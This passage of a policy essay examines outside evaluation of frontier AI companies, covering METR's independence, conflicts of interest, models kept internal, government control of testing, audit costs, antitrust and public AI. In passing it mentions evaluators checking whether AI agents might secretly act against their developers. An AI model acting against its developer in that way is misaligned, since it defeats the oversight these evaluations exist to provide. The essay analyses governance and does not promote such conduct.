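The best reply is that nobody can design a remedy without evidence. A legislator who wants to restrict dangerous internal testing needs to know that it happens, and a court needs proof that a company was careless. METR says it does its work because the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. Feffer and colleagues also provide some support, since red teamers in all six cases found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

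This shows that public evidence is necessary, but not that anyone will use it. A company's attitude to binding rules better indicates whether its testing is a step towards restraint or a substitute for it. OpenAI supported California's laws on who may audit AI companies, but those laws don't require audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require. If Bores is right, OpenAI prefers outside checks that it can change or end.

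### Computing power and political influence

Testing a model, however thoroughly, does not show who owns the computers that trained it. According to X-Risk Daily, SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing. So one of Anthropic's competitors is also a major supplier. Evaluators could find every version of Claude safe without learning how much influence this gives Musk over Anthropic. To learn that, they would need to read the contract and find out how quickly Anthropic could get the computing elsewhere.

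Tests of a model don't reveal a company's lobbying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were backing super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. These groups accused people concerned about AI safety of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Anthropic said all AI companies, including itself, needed more scrutiny.

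Auditors could examine some of AI companies' political spending, and campaign finance law already makes part of it public. But voters would learn only who was paying. Reducing the companies' influence would require limits on spending, stricter lobbying rules or politicians willing to turn the companies down.

### Models that stay inside the company

Outside scrutiny will become harder if companies stop releasing their best models. Mills reported in November that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another idea was to keep the most capable models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

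Keeping a dangerous model internal makes sense if the main concern is misuse by criminals, but it would also give the company a more powerful tool than its customers, competitors or regulators have. Outsiders can't investigate an internal model by buying a month's subscription, as Simon Willison did with Grok 4. If the internal model is good at AI research, the company can use it to build a better one and increase its lead.

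In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff made heavy use of "Model 2", an unreleased model that it doesn't plan to sell, for coding, agent work and generating data. Axios reported that the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Model 2 was also a smaller advance than the earlier one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. So a company may keep a model internal for ordinary reasons, but outsiders can't independently check whether those are the real reasons.

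Both companies responded to Mills's report by talking about safety. OpenAI said that new requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. Neither response addressed who else should have a say in how a company uses a model that outsiders can't buy.

METR has tested internal models at four companies, but only with their consent, and it studied whether AI agents might act against the company. That is a different problem from an executive using an obedient model to spy on a competitor or plan a political campaign. To detect such misuse, outsiders would need records of what senior staff asked the model to do, and someone outside the executive's control would have to choose which records to inspect.

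Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body, may ask for an outside review of the company's risk report, but hadn't done so for the August edition, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The yearly audits in Illinois will also cover internal use, but not until 2028.

### A small group of evaluators

If companies and governments start relying on outside evaluators, the evaluators will gain power too. They will choose which dangers to examine, and their judgement may determine whether the public trusts a model. Few people can do this work. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team.

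The people who can scrutinise AI companies from outside tend to know each other. Ryan Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research when METR hired him to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR now lists him among its staff. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

Many of the disputed connections involve effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. It gained support in the 2010s through causes such as malaria prevention, and some of its members later made AI safety a priority. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes how the movement helped shape and fund parts of AI safety research.

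Gyges sets out several links between METR and Anthropic:

- Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic.
- Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the research centre from which METR later split off.
- Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.
- METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which Coefficient Giving had funded.

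Gyges suspects that RAND and the donor tacitly understood that the money would go to METR, but admits there is no proof. Gyges also argues that free model use is a form of payment, since model use is what the companies sell.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. People in the field also argue that AI research has always been a small community and that former company staff are well suited to testing models.

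Critics disagree about the likely effect of these ties. Sacks says that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" exaggerates the dangers to win tougher regulation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) instead worries about undue industry influence. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that set up evaluation organizations, and asks whether people would trust a similar arrangement for oil or tobacco.

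An evaluator who fears human extinction might read too much into ambiguous behaviour, while one who hopes to work at Anthropic might soften a damaging conclusion. These biases wouldn't reliably cancel out, since the same person could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and be generous to a particular company.

Shared beliefs could also affect which subjects evaluators leave out. Evaluators who mostly study loss of control might accurately report that a chatbot isn't secretly working against its developer, but never examine how an employer uses it to monitor staff. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), who represent the civil society group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine effective governance. AlgorithmWatch's criticism differs from Sacks's because the group wants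 more accountability for companies.

METR can reply that it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, as well as donors close to effective altruism. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove. When Sacks attacked the wider movement, Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern about unprecedented risks.

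METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than any of these assurances. An organization that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have called the company's argument inadequate or suggested that its models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. That rules out simple loyalty, but METR's relationship with Anthropic could still subtly affect what it studies or how strongly it words a conclusion.

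The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has tried to set common rules. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and whose payment doesn't depend on their findings. It also calls for several evaluators in each company, free to explain where they disagree.

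*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes gaps in the Forum's longer standard for independence. The standard's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the standard can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. Better disclosure rules could fix the first two gaps fairly easily, but the third will last as long as companies decide whom to invite.

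Evaluators from outside this circle may have other conflicts. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the companies, and Curi mentions, as an alternative, businesses that already do evaluations. One of these, Accenture, is also a major customer of Anthropic, and that appears to break the Forum's rule against other significant business. Companies may therefore have to choose between evaluators with personal ties to the industry and evaluators with business ties to it. Training more people at universities and public institutes would help, but it would take years and require salaries closer to those the companies pay.

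### Governments that control the tests

A law could give evaluators access that companies can't withdraw, but it would also give the government more control over testing. In 2026, after Anthropic refused on safety grounds to accept some military uses of Claude, the Defense Department cut its use of the model and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Critics said that OpenAI's agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of American citizens.

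The government used that security designation in a dispute with a developer, and didn't base it on a model evaluation. If the same officials controlled safety tests, they could fail the imaginary chatbot because it refused to read citizens' messages, and describe the result as a technical finding. They could also approve an obedient model from a friendlier company without testing it properly.

Officials could also choose evaluators for political reasons. In September, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported, also in September, that Trump's supporters were trying to target Amodei. A government could reasonably exclude an evaluator for an undisclosed conflict of interest, but excluding everyone who takes catastrophic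 risks seriously would decide part of the evaluation's result in advance.

So far, the White House has mostly preferred to let companies police themselves. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official told Curi. Henry Papadatos, who directs the evaluation group SaferAI, replied that the companies' voluntary transparency was good but depended on their goodwill, which he didn't think was enough. American developers now face weak government oversight of their models and possible political retaliation.

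UK AISI published an embarrassing account of its own July incident, which is some evidence that a government tester can be candid. But it also funds METR, which it planned to ask to review that incident, so public funding doesn't remove conflicts of interest.

Besides requiring published evidence and a right of appeal, the law could have one agency assign evaluators and a separate regulator decide what to do about their findings. This would cost more and delay some decisions, but no single official could both choose the evaluators and punish the company.

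Musk has suggested another way to divide control: American and Chinese developers would review each other's models. Competitors would have little reason to be lenient, but they would have a strong reason to exaggerate faults and copy methods. Each government would also worry about what the other side learned.

### Whether audits protect large companies from competition

Regulation can help an established company if smaller competitors can't afford to comply. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* cites Vice President JD Vance's suggestion that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Sacks has called warnings about AI a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", an attempt to make regulation serve the companies it is supposed to control.

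An audit would cost little relative to the revenue of the developers covered by the Illinois law. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or a little over half a person-year. At a generous $1 million per person-year, that would cost about $530,000. The Illinois requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so an audit of that size would cost them at most about 0.1 percent of revenue.

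Suppose a proper yearly audit costs ten times as much, or $5 million. That would be about 1 percent of revenue for the smallest developer the law covers, and 0.05 percent for one with revenue of $10 billion. The smaller developer would be at a real disadvantage, but probably a minor one compared with the cost of computing. If a legislature required the same audit of a start-up with revenue of $5 million, the audit would take all of that revenue and put the company out of business.

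OpenAI's reported lobbying also counts against the idea that mandatory audits simply benefit the largest companies, because a company that expected an audit law to eliminate its competitors would have good reason to support it. Anthropic might still benefit more than OpenAI, since it has promised more outside access and already has evaluators in its offices.

Rules on openly released models could protect large companies from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies warn policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and both could gain from stricter scrutiny of them. If a law required every developer to monitor all use of its model and shut it down on request, OpenAI could comply, but a developer whose model people run on their own computers could not. Legislators could reduce this danger by tying each duty to a specific risk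 and publishing an estimate of its effect on competition.

### Open models, competition law and public ownership

Researchers, start-ups and advocates of open models argue that broad access is essential for competition and scientific progress. With open models, a developer also can't withdraw access after a bad report, a safeguard that no evaluation contract has provided. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can inspect the weights, retrain the model or check other people's findings.

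Openness restrains a company only as far as the company chooses to be open, and developers can keep their best models and training data to themselves. The main drawback of releasing a model openly is that nobody can recall it. If a criminal finds a way to get poison recipes from it, the developer can fix the next version but can't delete the copies people already have. The case for releasing a model therefore depends on what it can do, and somebody has to test that before release.

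Competition law could address ownership directly. The AI Now Institute favours strong antitrust enforcement, which could block mergers, stop suppliers from favouring their own AI companies or break up a dominant company. A regulator might, for example, forbid a company that rents out computing power from also selling a frontier model. Customers would have more suppliers to choose from, and no single owner could cut off a competitor's access to computing power.

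Antitrust cases are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. An AI market could change completely in that time. Splitting a company can also waste money if the parts each have to do the same expensive research.

More competition might also make it harder for any company to insist on safer terms. After Anthropic refused the Defense Department, another supplier was ready within hours. That limited Anthropic's power over the government, but it also weakened the company's power to refuse a use it considered dangerous. Anyone who wants to break up AI companies would need separate rules on surveillance and military use, because competition won't create them.

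Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal have argued for a public option, in which the US government would build and run some of its own AI infrastructure and models. A public developer could publish more about its methods and serve users whom private companies neglect. It would also give the government its own expertise.

A public developer would be expensive to run at the frontier. Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX alone costs $15 billion a year, and UK AISI's annual budget of £66 million would pay for about two days of that computing. A public developer would also need its own independent evaluators, because officials who own a model have more opportunity to use it for political ends than officials who only test one.

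A government could buy computing power for evaluators and academics for much less than it would cost to build a frontier model. METR would then no longer need free tokens from the companies it assesses, and more people could learn to do its work. Evaluators and academics would still need permission to test an unreleased model, unless the law gave them a right to test it.
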